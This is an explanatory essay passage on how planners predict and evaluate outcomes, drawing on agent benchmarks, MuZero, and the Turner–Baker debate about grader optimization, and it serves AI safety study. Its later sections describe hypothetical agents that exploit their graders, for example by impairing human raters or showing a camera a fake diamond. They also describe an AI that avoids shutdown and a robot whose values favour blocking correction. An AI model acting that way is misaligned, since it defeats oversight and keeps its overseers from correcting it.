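| Jev, shown the text that would follow each command | 79 |
| Jev, also shown which new commands would become possible | 116 |
| A word-matching rule with the same information | 18 |

One task was to put a clean butter knife in a drawer. Without the code, Jev took the dirty knife straight to the drawer, which the instructions mentioned. When the code showed that going to the sink would let it clean the knife, Jev went to the sink. The word-matching rule had the same information but solved only 18 games, so the predicted outcomes were of little use without a good way to judge them.

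The exact copy of the game gave Jev an advantage that a real agent wouldn't have, because it revealed what was in a closed cabinet before anyone opened it. When Gao, Zhang and colleagues removed newly revealed objects from the real next states in their ALFWorld substitution test, success fell from 70.4% to 59.1%. But hidden information explains only part of Jev's improvement. Yang, Tang and colleagues found that showing the outcomes also raised its accuracy from 36% to 79% at steps where the history already contained everything Jev needed but the wording of the task suggested the wrong command.

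They found the same pattern in simple two-player games, in which both players choose at the same time. In one game, Jev's payoffs depended on which of three columns the opponent chose:

| Jev's action | Column X | Column Y | Column Z | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 54 | 2 | 83 | 46.3 |
| C | 86 | 85 | 62 | 77.7 |

The opponent's own payoffs were always highest in column Z, so a rational opponent would choose Z, and Jev should choose B. Jev preferred C, which had the higher average payoff. In 90 games where the highest average was misleading, Jev chose correctly 33% of the time on its own and 98% of the time when the code gave it the opponent's choice.

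Jev could usually predict the opponent's choice if asked separately. When the code put this prediction into the next question, Jev chose correctly 94% of the time. But when the prediction was wrong, Jev still chose the best reply to it in 24 of 26 cases. A judge like this gives little protection against prediction errors, even if its own judgment is sound.

Yang, Tang and colleagues also had Jev control a simulated robot arm that stacks boxes. When Jev chose the force of each motor, it solved none of 20 problems. When it chose among prepared skills such as "lift," which code carried out with the help of a physics simulation, it solved 9, and a hand-written controller solved 8. The two setups differed in the available actions as well as the predictions, so the improvement can't be credited to prediction alone. On new instructions, Jev solved 22 of 40 problems and the hand-written controller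 solved 3.

These tests measured success when planners chose from short lists of options. In ALFWorld, the code predicted only one command ahead, and its predictions were exact, so there were no prediction errors to exploit.

Ashok, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *How to Train Your World Model*, used learned predictions instead. They compared language models that chose an action directly with the same models using a world model. To use the world model, the language model proposed five actions, the world model predicted what would follow each one, and the language model rated the predictions from 1 to 10. The table gives the results for the largest of the four language models tested. A score of 1 is the reward the language model earned when the real environment supplied the outcomes.

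| Environment | Choosing directly | Untrained world model | Trained world model |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 0.82 | 0.67 | 0.89 |
| TextWorld (text quests) | 0.85 | 0.76 | 0.92 |
| WebShop (online shopping) | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.94 |
| Sotopia (negotiation) | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.98 |
| Chameleon (a bluffing game) | 0.78 | −0.05 | 0.73 |

For this model, untrained predictions were worse than no predictions in four of the five environments. Across all four language models, a trained world model beat choosing directly in 17 of 20 cases. The models that chose directly didn't rate five candidates, so this comparison lacks the control that Q-PPO provides. It also measures success only under modest search pressure, with five candidates throughout.

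The three exceptions were all in Chameleon, where the world model has to predict what other players will say. Ashok and colleagues also built a world model that looked up similar moves in past games before predicting. Its predictions in Chameleon were more accurate, and it raised the largest model's score to 0.87, compared with 0.78 when that model chose directly.

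## Does the distinction survive when one model both predicts and evaluates?

In WM-PPO, separately trained parts predicted the next state and estimated its value. Many language agents use a single model for both. Their score still has the form U(M(p)), but M and U draw on the same knowledge, so they may make the same mistakes.

Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Is Your LLM Secretly a World Model of the Internet?*, introduced an agent of this kind called WebDreamer, which carries out tasks on websites. An agent often can't undo an action on a real website, such as placing an order, so it can't try every option and go back. WebDreamer uses the language model GPT-4o to imagine the results instead:

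1. GPT-4o proposes several actions for the current page and drops those that seem irrelevant.
2. For each remaining action, it writes a short description of how the page would change.
3. It rates each imagined result at 1 if the task would be complete, 0.5 if it would be on track, and 0 if the action looks wrong. An action's score is the average over several imagined results and ratings.
4. The agent carries out the action with the highest score and starts again from the new page.

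WebDreamer completed 37 of 100 tasks from Online-Mind2Web, a benchmark that uses real websites, while an agent that acted without imagining results completed 26. That is a difference of only 11 tasks, but WebDreamer also had a higher success rate on two other benchmarks, at 23.6% versus 17.6% and 25.0% versus 20.2%.

When GPT-4o rated the proposed actions directly, without imagining their results, it did only slightly better than the agent that didn't compare actions. Imagining two or three steps ahead helped less than imagining one. For the later steps, GPT-4o tended to pick actions that suited the task even if the predicted page didn't offer them. Every imagined sequence then looked fairly good, so the ratings barely differed.

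### What a model gains from its own predictions

Removing the imagined result also removes the text that describes each action, so Gu and colleagues' test doesn't show which of the two helped. In *Self-Simulation as Knowledge Restatement in LLM Agents*, Chen and Chen (2026) kept a planner like WebDreamer fixed and changed only the note attached to each action. Some notes were placebos that had the form of a prediction but no useful content.

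Chen and Chen tested three open language models with about 8, 27 and 31 billion parameters on 1,590 decisions from ALFWorld, the household text game. Each decision offered the best action, two other possible actions, and one that was impossible at that moment, such as taking an object from a shelf the player had left. To identify the best action, they used a conventional planning program that had the location of every object and could find the shortest way to finish the task after each action. Guessing would be right about 26% of the time.

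| Note attached to each action | Llama-8B | Qwen-27B | Gemma-31B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.7% | 85.3% | 85.3% |
| Neutral text of the same length | 66.5% | 85.2% | 85.2% |
| What the action is meant to achieve | 69.6% | 86.4% | 87.0% |
| The model's own simulation | 66.5% | 85.2% | 85.3% |
| The model's simulation of a different action | 62.5% | 78.2% | 77.0% |
| True outcome | 78.7% | 93.8% | 93.3% |
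| True outcome with success and failure swapped | 57.9% | 77.8% | 75.5% |

True outcomes raised accuracy by 8 to 11 points, while the models' own simulations changed it by at most 1.2 points. Misleading notes made the models' choices much worse, so the models weren't ignoring the notes.

In one game, Llama-8B had to look at a CD under a desk lamp and was standing at the garbage can where it had just seen the CD. Without notes, it rated the right action, taking the CD, at 7.34 out of 9 and a useless one, going to the garbage can, at 6.82. Its simulation of going to the garbage can described arriving there and finding the CD, which raised that action's score to 7.47 and put it ahead of taking the CD. With the true outcome, "Nothing happens," going to the garbage can scored 5.04.

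Predicting whether an action would work at all mattered most for the choice. Llama-8B's simulations described 86% of the impossible actions as succeeding. The larger models' simulations did so for only 25% and 27%, but their correct predictions of failure were often unnecessary. These models predicted the failure in 84% and 80% of the decisions where they had already ranked the impossible action last, compared with 62% of the other decisions. When Chen and Chen corrected only the prediction of whether each action would work, accuracy rose above the no-note condition by 5.2 points for Llama-8B and by 2.1 and 2.3 points for the larger models.

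In 572 of the decisions, the best action was to look somewhere new. In those decisions, seeing the true outcome raised the models' accuracy by 18 to 21 points because it revealed what was there. The models could only guess this in their own simulations, which changed accuracy by between −3.0 and +2.1 points.

### Why the same predictions help over a whole game

Chen and Chen also had the two larger models play 134 new games from start to finish. They added a note that only repeats what the player last saw at the place where the action leads and contains no prediction.

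| How the agent chose | Qwen-27B | Gemma-31B |
|---|---|---|
| First choice, without rating any actions | 74.6% | 77.6% |
| Rating actions without notes | 81.3% | 70.9% |
| Rating with recalled observations | 87.3% | 72.4% |
| Rating with its own simulations | 90.3% | 76.9% |
| Rating with true outcomes | 88.8% | 77.6% |

Over whole games, the simulations helped about as much as the true outcomes. For Qwen-27B, the simulations added 9.0 points compared with rating without notes, and recalled observations alone added 6.0. For Gemma-31B, the simulations added 6.0 points, while recalled observations alone added only 1.5, a gain that could be due to chance.

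Chen and Chen's explanation is that a bare command such as "go to shelf 3" doesn't show what the player has already found there, and that information may be far back in a long history. A simulation repeats it when the model chooses a move. With simulations, Qwen-27B revisited places less often (32% of its moves between places instead of 39%), and its games took 13.7 steps on average instead of 17.3.

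Some of the guesses in the simulations were also useful. When Qwen-27B followed a prediction that the object it needed was in a new place, the object was there 32% of the time, compared with 16% for first visits without notes.

The size of the gain from simulation depends on the comparison. Gemma-31B did worse when it rated actions without notes than when it took its first choice, and adding simulations only made up for that loss. Gu and colleagues didn't test a note restating earlier pages, so part of WebDreamer's gain may also come from restating what GPT-4o already had in its history. But websites are less predictable than ALFWorld, and larger models may simulate them better than the three that Chen and Chen tested.

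### Errors shared by the predictor and the evaluator

When different models predict and evaluate, an error in one sometimes offsets an error in the other. When one model does both, its errors are less likely to offset each other if they come from the same gap in its knowledge.

In the earlier example with 1,000 plans, the prediction and value errors were independent, with standard deviations of 2 and 1. Suppose instead that they are perfectly correlated, so that when the model predicts too good an outcome, it also overrates that outcome. The variance of the total error is then (2 + 1)² = 9 instead of 4 + 1 = 5. The winning plan's average score rises from 7.9 to 10.2, but its average true worth falls from 1.3 to 1.0. If the errors were perfectly negatively correlated, they would partly offset each other. The variance would be (2 − 1)² = 1, and the winning plan would be worth 2.3 on average.

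Chen and Chen gave each model simulations written by another, though they didn't measure how closely the two errors are related. Llama-8B's accuracy rose by 5.0 points with simulations from Qwen-27B, and the share of its choices that were impossible fell from 20.7% to 12.5%. Llama-8B's simulations lowered accuracy by 3.3 points for Qwen-27B and 2.5 for Gemma-31B. Simulations from Qwen-27B didn't help Gemma-31B, whose accuracy changed by −1.0 points.

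A second model therefore helps only if its predictions contain information the evaluator lacks, and even a strong evaluator doesn't reliably reject bad predictions. The two larger models rarely chose impossible actions on their own, but they did worse when a weaker model described those actions as succeeding.

WebDreamer shows a similar pattern. When GPT-4o rated simulations from a much smaller model, Qwen2-VL-7B, success on two of the three benchmarks was 17.2% and 19.2%, slightly lower than with no simulations. After Gu and colleagues trained the small model on 3.1 million web interactions, success rose to 21.9% and 24.0%. Training on recorded outcomes gives a model information that prompting can't. A review by Li and colleagues cites trained models that predict single steps in games like ALFWorld with about 99% accuracy, but WM-PPO's trained world model could rarely predict exactly which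 new objects the player would find.

These tests compared only a few actions at a time. Neither study tried a wider search, which would have more chances to find an action that the model both mispredicts and overrates.

When one model both predicts and evaluates, engineers can still check its written predictions, for example by comparing Llama-8B's description of finding the CD with the game's output.

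### Direct scorers that predict internally

A program can also make predictions that engineers never see. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove in *General agents contain world models* that an agent able to achieve a wide enough range of goals must have learned how its environment works (the conference version is titled *General agents need world models*).

The theorem assumes a finite number of states, each reachable from every other, and fixed probabilities for what follows each action. The agent observes the whole state and doesn't choose at random. A goal is a series of steps to achieve in order, or a choice between several such series, and its *depth* is the number of steps in the longest one. For every goal of depth n or less, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance.

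The proof recovers the probabilities from the agent's choices. Suppose the park gate is open with a fixed probability each time the delivery robot tries it. An experimenter gives the robot a goal with two alternatives: flash a green light and then find the gate open on at most k of the next 100 tries, or flash a red light and then find it open on more than k. A perfect robot flashes the light for the more likely alternative. If the gate is open 80% of the time, the robot flashes red for every k up to 79 and green from 80 on. The experimenter can infer the 80% from the value of k at which the robot switches, even if the robot never produces a forecast.

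For an imperfect agent, the error in the recovered probability is limited by:

error ≤ √[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))]

If the true probability P is 0.8 and δ = 0.1, the estimate is off by at most 0.06 for goals of depth 101 and at most 0.006 for goals of depth 10,001.

Richens and colleagues also tested a version of the method on agents trained in a small random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. These agents failed completely at some goals, which breaks the theorem's assumption. The recovered model was still accurate on average, and it improved as the agents managed deeper goals. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that choose at random or see only part of the state, and requires success on far fewer goals.

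Richens and colleagues point out that the theorem proves the policy contains the information, but not that the agent plans with it. A table of the best action for every situation and goal would also satisfy the theorem, and looking up an entry involves no prediction.

The theorem also doesn't cover many direct scorers, because they serve only one goal. The second delivery robot's score of 14 for the park would be the same whether the gate is shut 20% of the time or the trip always takes 6 minutes. The theorem also excludes agents that need to succeed only in the next step. Richens and colleagues prove that such an agent can choose perfectly even when nothing about the probabilities can be inferred from its choices.

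The guarantee is also weak for rare events. With P = 0.001 and the same δ and depth 101, the limit on the error is about 0.005, nearly five times the probability. A capable agent may therefore contain no useful estimate of the probability of a 1-in-1,000 outcome. A search can do great harm if it finds a rare large error, as in the earlier example.

Researchers have to look inside a network to find out whether it makes predictions when it chooses. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) examined an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. The agent had no built-in world model, but parts of its internal state corresponded to squares of the puzzle and represented future moves and some of their effects on the boxes. The paper concludes that the agent probably plans by searching over a learned, implicit model. Engineers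 couldn't easily run a substitution test on such an agent, because it has no separate world model to replace.

### World models trained to predict value

Some planners have a separate world model that isn't designed to predict the world. In *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020) argue that a model with limited capacity should learn only what affects planning. They call two models *value equivalent* for a set of policies and value functions if, for every policy and value function in the set, both models give the same expected sum of the next reward and the discounted value of the next state.

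For the delivery robot, a model that predicts with certainty that the trip through the park will take 6 minutes is as good as one that forecasts the gate, because both give 14 points under the original table. But this equivalence depends on the values. For the ice cream parcel, the model that forecasts the gate gives 10 points, while the other model still gives 14.

*Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) introduced MuZero, the best-known planner of this kind. One network turns the board or screen into a list of numbers. A second takes this list and a possible action and returns a new list and a predicted reward. A third estimates the value of each list and which actions look promising. Schrittwieser and colleagues trained all three together to match real rewards, the actions chosen by search, and improved estimates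 of value. The training does not require the lists to describe the real state of the game.

MuZero matched its predecessor AlphaZero in chess, shogi and Go, although only AlphaZero had the rules built in. In Go, MuZero still matched AlphaZero when both programs searched for 10 seconds per move, about a hundred times as long as in training. On Atari video games, more search helped only slightly, and the gains stopped at about 100 simulated lines of play.

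MuZero is structured like a planner that predicts consequences, but its predictions are harder to check. Engineers can compare a predicted reward with the real one, but they can't do the same for a predicted state, because it is a list of numbers with no fixed meaning outside the network. If the value assigned to a list is wrong, they can't easily tell whether the network that predicts lists produced the wrong one or the network that evaluates them misjudged it.

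He, Moerland and colleagues (2023), in *What model does MuZero learn?*, tested how well such models evaluate unfamiliar behavior. They trained MuZero to balance a pole, land a spacecraft, and play the Atari game Breakout. Then they compared predicted and real rewards for every possible sequence of 8 actions in the first task and 4 in the others. The error was larger for sequences that MuZero was less likely to take. In the first two tasks, models from early in training also misjudged the better policies that the same program learned later, so a search with an early model might not have rated them as better.

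He and colleagues then tested the models in a search. They removed the learned values and instead estimated the value of the rest of each plan through random play inside the model. When the search treated all actions as equally promising, it failed completely on the lander task and Breakout, and did much worse on the pole task than the same search with a true simulator. When MuZero's learned policy guided the search toward familiar actions, planning improved on that policy in the pole and lander tasks but not in Breakout.

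The learned policy is usually considered a way to save time. He et al. found that it also keeps the search where the model is more accurate, much like the penalties for unfamiliar plans described earlier. This may help explain why long searches didn't hurt MuZero in Go, where its policy guided them. The results don't show how often the unguided search failed because it picked overrated plans, since the model's errors could also have made it miss good ones.

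### Which prediction errors affect decisions

Value-equivalent models rest on the idea that a planner can ignore much of the world. *Not All Errors Matter* (Wang, Fan and Huang, 2026) tested this idea in a small grid world where an agent picks up a key, opens a door and reaches a goal. Twelve numbers describe each state. Six matter, such as the agent's position and whether it holds the key, and six describe distractions, such as a changing color. The planner had exact values, so any failure it would not have had with a perfect model came from the predictions.

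They built 48 world models by adding different amounts of random noise to the two groups of numbers, and trained seven more on recorded data. Two of the noisy models had total errors within 1% of each other, but the planner succeeded 97% of the time with the one whose noise was all in the distractions and 37% of the time with the other.

Across all 55 models, total error had a rank correlation of only −0.25 with success, where −1 would mean that success fell with every increase in error. The correlation was −0.84 when counting only errors in the six numbers that matter. Searching four steps ahead instead of one made these errors more harmful, while errors in the distractions did no harm at any search depth.

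Which numbers matter depends on the task. In a second version, the color showed which of two goals was safe. A planner using a model with noise in the color succeeded 97% of the time in the original task but only 82% in this one. A model that had learned to ignore the color because it didn't affect value in an earlier task would have the same weakness.

Chen and Chen's results fit this pattern, because whether an action would work affected the choice far more than which objects were named in the simulation. But knowing which variables matter isn't always enough. Neither measure of error correctly ranked the seven trained models by the planner's success rate. The planner succeeded only 4% of the time with the model that had the smallest error on the relevant numbers, because that model's predictions drifted away from its training data.

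Another model was trained on random moves, in which the agent rarely picked up the key. Its average errors were small, but it didn't predict that the agent would be holding the key after picking it up. In its predictions, the agent therefore never got through the door, and the planner succeeded 0% of the time. Wang, Fan and Huang recommend measuring errors separately for such critical events. They computed their averages on random or partly expert actions instead of the planner's choices, so these could also miss errors that only a search would find.

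## Is every evaluation step open to exploitation by its own planner?

Most of the failures so far came from particular faults, such as the wrong labels on Wall or a points table that left out breakage. In 2022, the AI safety researchers Alex Turner and Garrett Baker argued that the problem is general. If an agent's only aim is a high rating, it will look for plans that exploit errors in the *grader*, their term for whatever produces the rating. The grader can be a person, a prediction of what a person would say, or a formula inside the agent. The agent doesn't have to tamper with anything, because a plan can exploit a formula that exists only in the agent's own calculations.

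Their main illustration is a mother whose son misbehaves at school. In the thought experiment, she can choose what he will care about:

- *Evaluation-child* cares about doing what his mother would rate as working hard and behaving well. His mental model of her imagines the consequences of each plan and gives it a number, and he picks the plan with the highest number.
- *Value-child* cares about working hard and behaving well. If he expects a plan to make him lazy, he drops it.

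At first, both children work hard. Then evaluation-child notices his mother's crush on the gym teacher. His model of her gives slightly higher ratings to plans that keep him near the teacher, so he puts less effort into his work and more into staying near the teacher. Once he is far more intelligent, he studies how the model produces its ratings. He might discover that it gives a rating of 10 million, instead of the usual 8 or 9, to a plan in which he draws strange symbols on a blackboard with his head tilted at 63 degrees. Value-child has no reason to look for such a plan, because it doesn't involve hard work.

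Both children predict consequences but differ in what they are trying to achieve, so the argument draws a different distinction from the one between predicting outcomes and scoring plans directly.

Turner later clarified that the argument applies to a person whose only aim is to find the plan he would rate highest. Someone who thinks of five ways to spend the day with his brother and picks the one that sounds most fun is using ratings, but his aim is a fun day, so the argument does not apply to him. The argument also concerns what a trained agent aims for, not whether engineers used ratings to train it.

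Turner and Baker raise the same objection to exhaustive search, in which a planner rates every possible plan and takes the one with the highest rating. An agent with 10 possible actions at each of 100 steps has 10^100 plans to choose from. Suppose the evaluator mistakenly rates one plan in a trillion very highly. A random sample of 1,000 plans has about a one in a billion chance of containing such a plan, but an exhaustive search considers every such plan and so suffers from the strongest possible form of the optimizer's curse.

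### Three ways to rate a plan for making diamonds

To show that the problem doesn't depend on complicated goals, Turner and Baker consider an agent that should make as many diamonds as possible. They describe three evaluators and how a plan could fool each one:

| How the agent rates a plan | What an exhaustive search could find |
|---|---|
| People with enhanced abilities think for 5,000 years about how many diamonds the plan will produce in the next 100 years, then write down a number | A sequence of actions that impairs the people who study it, so that they stop early and write down a huge number |
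| A world model predicts the state of the world in 100 years, and a formula counts the diamond crystal in it | A plan whose results the model mispredicts, something the formula wrongly counts as diamond, or diamonds that exist only around the time of the count |
| A world model predicts the future using a humanlike concept of a diamond, and a learned concern for diamonds responds more strongly the more of them it predicts | Objects that trigger the concept more strongly than real diamonds do |

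The people in the first row act as a direct scorer, since the agent gives them a plan and gets back a number. They could honestly misjudge what the plan will do or what counts as a diamond. But if the plan impairs them, their number no longer reflects a judgment about either.

Prediction errors and value errors are easier to separate with the diamond counter. A false forecast is a prediction error. If the forecast is right but the formula counts the wrong material, the mistake is a value error. A plan that supplies diamonds only temporarily also exploits a value error, because the designers wanted diamonds that last and the formula counts them at only one moment.

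The learned concern is harder to classify. Suppose the world model correctly predicts the physical structure of some objects but wrongly labels them diamonds. We could attribute the error to the model, which produced the label, or to the concern, which relied on it, much like the error with the parcel that was in two places.

Turner and Baker say that all three evaluators fail under exhaustive search. Two of the three predict outcomes before valuing them, so predicting outcomes does not by itself prevent the failure.

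This argument is about what a huge set of plans probably contains. It is not a proof, and it has exceptions. A tic-tac-toe program that can only place marks can safely search every line of play, because the rules determine both the outcome and its value. Turner and Baker still list tic-tac-toe among the tasks that would go wrong, because they imagine a highly intelligent agent that can take any action in the real world.

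A reader pointed out another exception. A rule could give 1 point for sitting on a chair and chewing gum in one exact way, and 0 for everything else. Turner agreed that such a rule can't be exploited, but it works only if the designers already know which plan they want. His claim is about evaluators that must score plans their designers couldn't have come up with.

Turner also doubts that a better grader would solve the problem. He was about 95% confident that nobody will train a grader that is secure against an equally intelligent agent, and about 90% confident even if the grader is somewhat smarter than the agent. Rejecting suspicious plans doesn't solve it either, because the test for suspicious plans becomes part of the evaluator and must also be right about every plan.

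### What if the agent's own values are slightly wrong?

Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, agreed that people should take this argument seriously for agents that search widely for high ratings. But he didn't accept that value-child is therefore the safer design, because the process of giving the child his values can go wrong too. Shah imagines an "almost-value-child" who values challenging things that require hard work. This child enrolls in harder and harder courses and gets worse and worse grades, without trying to fool anyone.

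The delivery robot fails in the same way when its points table leaves out breakage. It picks the park because of this error in its values, even though it has no grader.

Shah therefore wants to compare the risk that an agent aiming for ratings will trick its evaluator with the risk that an agent with its own values will have the wrong ones. Showing that one of these risks is serious doesn't show that it is the larger one.

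Turner replied that values don't have to be exact. He compared a person who is fanatical about pink diamonds with one who prefers white diamonds. He would expect either of them to make diamonds if they became superintelligent, but he wouldn't expect this of a superintelligent AI that aims for high ratings of its diamond production.

Shah answered that some mistakes are worse than a preference for another color. If people reward an agent for thinking about pretty, transparent rocks, because those thoughts happened to lead to diamonds, it might later fill the universe with clear quartz. He argued that graders don't have to be perfect either, as long as the agent can't exploit the errors that remain.

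Another participant suggested that aiming for ratings adds a second gap, because ratings may differ from an agent's built-in goals, which may already differ from what people really want. Shah thought the size of the gaps matters more than their number. For example, he would expect an AI with exactly his current goals to act much as he would want after long reflection.

### How did the agent come up with its plans?

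Turner also argued that an agent's values guide its search. An agent that cares about diamonds can predict that a certain kind of search would turn up a plan that deceives it. It expects such a search to produce few diamonds, so it spends its time on better ways to make them. It can still make mistakes, but it wants to avoid them, while an agent that aims for high ratings benefits from mistakes that raise its ratings. Turner added that he usually considers at most three plans, and that most of the work goes into thinking of them.

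Shah replied that whether a short list is safe depends on how the agent generated the plans on it. The earlier example with 1,000 plans and normally distributed errors shows how large this effect can be. If a planner picks the best of three random plans, the winner's score is 1.7 points too high on average. If each of the three plans has already beaten 999 others on the same score, the planner still compares only three plans, but the winner is the best of 3,000, and its score is 7.2 points too high on average.

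Turner argued that an agent's training also shapes the plans it thinks of. An agent that earned rewards by raising a grader's output would learn to propose plans such as studying the grader's code, while one that earned rewards by collecting diamonds would propose plans about diamonds. But such training works only if it rewarded the right things, which was Shah's original concern. If trainers mistakenly rewarded an agent for putting a picture of a diamond in front of a camera, the agent may have learned to value pictures.

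Turner wrote a rough program for an agent that cares about diamonds:

1. Start with an empty plan.
2. Think of five possible changes to it.
3. Use a world model to predict the consequences of a change, and rate them with a learned concern for diamonds.
4. Keep a change if it raises the rating, and repeat until no change does.

Shah asked why a consequence-predicting planner with a limited search didn't count as an agent that optimizes a grader's output. Turner compared the planner to gradient descent, which reduces a network's error step by step but doesn't find the best of all possible networks. He acknowledged having no exact definition of the difference.

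The results on Wall show that a limited search is not enough to prevent exploitation, because the cross-entropy method also improves its plans gradually and still lost many plans that worked. But that planner couldn't predict when its own search would go wrong, an ability Turner's argument relies on. Two simple substitutes for this ability, stopping the search early and the round-trip check, did help. Researchers designed both, so these results don't show that an agent would develop such safeguards because it cares about its goal.

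### Who decides what counts as an error?

Turner also objects that graders make a system work against itself, because the agent tries to fool the grader and the grader tries to prevent it. Shah thought the same conflict arises between people and an agent with its own values. People try to make the agent's values match theirs, while the agent looks for plans that score well on whatever values it has.

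Steven Byrnes, who also works on AI safety, explained why this conflict is easy to miss. Suppose a programmer who wants diamonds builds an agent that also wants them but has a slightly different idea of what a diamond is. If the agent finds an easy way to make things that only it counts as diamonds, the programmer will see an exploit, while the agent will see an excellent way to make diamonds. This conflict is visible inside a system with a separate grader, but it seems to disappear when the values are built into the agent, only because the description leaves out the programmer.

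An agent's desire to avoid errors therefore covers only what the agent would consider an error. A commenter, tailcalled, gave an example of this limit. Value-child reads some popular neuroscience and decides that brain surgery would make him less distracted. He asks a friend to operate on him, and he dies. Turner agreed that this could happen, but pointed out that value-child wasn't looking for a way to fool himself.

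Value-child's goal was fine in this case, but he was wrong about the surgery. If he had known more, he would have rejected the plan by his own standards. Almost-value-child, however, could know everything about his courses and still enroll in the hardest ones.

### Falling for one's own ideas

Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI safety, pointed out that people already do what Turner recommends. They consider few plans and can think about their own thinking, yet they fall for scams, join cults and invent strange ideologies. Turner attributed most of these cases to people who shape ideas to win over others. Dai replied that many such ideologies come from people who were sincerely trying to answer hard questions for themselves. Turner accepted this as evidence that dangerous ideas are more common than he had assumed, but he didn't think it affected his main argument.

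Dai then suggested that an advanced AI might have to explore as many ideas as human society does to be as capable. If one idea in a million is dangerously misleading, a person who considers 1,000 ideas has about a 0.1% chance of coming across one, while an AI that considers 10 million will come across about ten. The AI may also think about unfamiliar subjects, where misleading ideas could be more common.

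Dai and Turner also disagreed about efficiency. Dai worried that an AI that doesn't look for the best possible plan would lose to one that does. Turner thought the opposite, because an exhaustive search puts effort into the most misleading plans and then more effort into defending against them. He preferred an agent that rules out large parts of the search in advance. Dai answered that such an agent could still find a misleading plan in the part that remains.

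Dai also compared the problem to that of charitable funders, who know that some applicants write proposals to win money. The funders respond by improving their checks, not by giving up on evaluating proposals. Turner agreed that this makes sense when such applicants already exist, but said he wouldn't include one in a system he was designing from scratch.

### Does uncertainty about the future limit the search?

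One person who replied to Dai claimed that useful AI won't rely on exhaustive search. Prediction errors grow with every step, so a planner that picks the plan with the highest score for the distant future is mostly selecting noise. This person recommended a rule such as *softmax*, which picks plans at random but makes higher-scoring plans more likely.

It also claimed that when the distant future is very uncertain, planners with different goals all end up seeking *empowerment*, so small mistakes in their values stop mattering. *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need* describes agents that seek their own empowerment as pursuing things like knowledge, wealth, influence and power. A fully altruistic agent would seek empowerment only for others.

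Dai didn't see how softmax would remove the danger. He imagined a superintelligent AI with flawed values that assigns a much higher expected value to staying on than to obeying a shutdown order. In the simplest version of softmax, the probability of each option is proportional to e raised to its score. If staying on scores 10 points higher, the AI shuts down about once in 22,000 times.

The claim about empowerment isn't fully reassuring either. If an agent with slightly wrong values gains power for itself, it will be better able to act on those values later.

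Uncertainty also limits a search only if the planner knows how uncertain its predictions are. On Wall, the predicted futures of failing plans looked as ordinary as those of working ones. And many exploits don't depend on the distant future. The plan to put a picture in front of the vault's camera, for instance, could succeed within minutes.

### Can a planner discover its own mistakes?

An agent can find mistakes in its predictions more easily than mistakes in its values. Suppose the delivery robot can check a camera at the park gate before it leaves. If the gate is open, it takes the park route and scores 16. If the gate is shut, it takes the street and scores 13 instead of 6. With a 20% chance that the gate is shut, checking raises its average score from 14 to 0.8 × 16 + 0.2 × 13 = 15.4. So the robot has a reason to check, by its own points table, and over time the camera will also show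 whether 20% is the right figure.

Suppose the table leaves out breakage, and the robot often finds a broken parcel at the end of the park route. Even if the robot learns to predict breakage perfectly, the park route still scores 14, because observations don't change the points in the table.

If the designers correct the robot's table by adding a penalty for breakage, the robot will switch to the street, which scores only 13 in the old table. By the old table, allowing the correction therefore scores 1 point less per trip than preventing it. Turner and Baker describe something similar in value-child, who works out how his values might drift as he grows up and tries to prevent it. This would protect almost-value-child's values as well as good ones.

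Observation can still correct some value errors. KataGo's estimates of who is winning are learned values, but they predict a result that the rules define, so lost games can show that the estimates are wrong. However, game records cannot show that winning is the wrong goal.

Consequence prediction has a limited advantage over scoring plans directly, because a world model can learn from everything the planner observes, whether or not anyone rates it. A reward model trained on people's ratings learns nothing from a broken parcel until someone rates the delivery. The advantage over a Q-function is smaller, because real rewards can correct the Q-function's scores whether the mistake was about the outcome or the outcome's value.

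The advantage disappears if the evidence comes too late or not at all. A planner that forecasts diamonds 100 years ahead can't wait that long to check its forecast, and a robot that tips over a bottle learns of its mistake only after the bottle falls. In the vault, a perfect picture of the diamond produces the same footage as the real diamond, so watching longer doesn't help. The planner also has to test its model against sound data, unlike the mislabeled data on Wall.

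Wrong values can also keep a planner from correcting its predictions. If the points table ignores breakage, the robot gains no points by finding out whether the park route breaks parcels. It has no reason to check, so its forecast may stay wrong as well.

To learn about values, a planner needs an assumption that connects what it observes with what is good. In a comment on Turner's work, Vivek Hebbar described an agent that treats its evaluator as an imperfect guide to an ideal evaluator. Such an agent could conclude that an exhaustive search would find plans its evaluator overrates, and decide not to search that way. But it would need further evidence to identify those plans.

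Customers' complaints could provide such evidence. Suppose the robot starts with a 50% probability that breakage matters, and its designers tell it that a complaint is nine times as likely if breakage matters than if it doesn't. One complaint then raises the probability to 90%. The robot can observe how often people complain, but it has to rely on its designers to tell it that a complaint indicates a bad outcome. If they had instead told it to minimize complaints, it could do so by delivering only to people who never complain.
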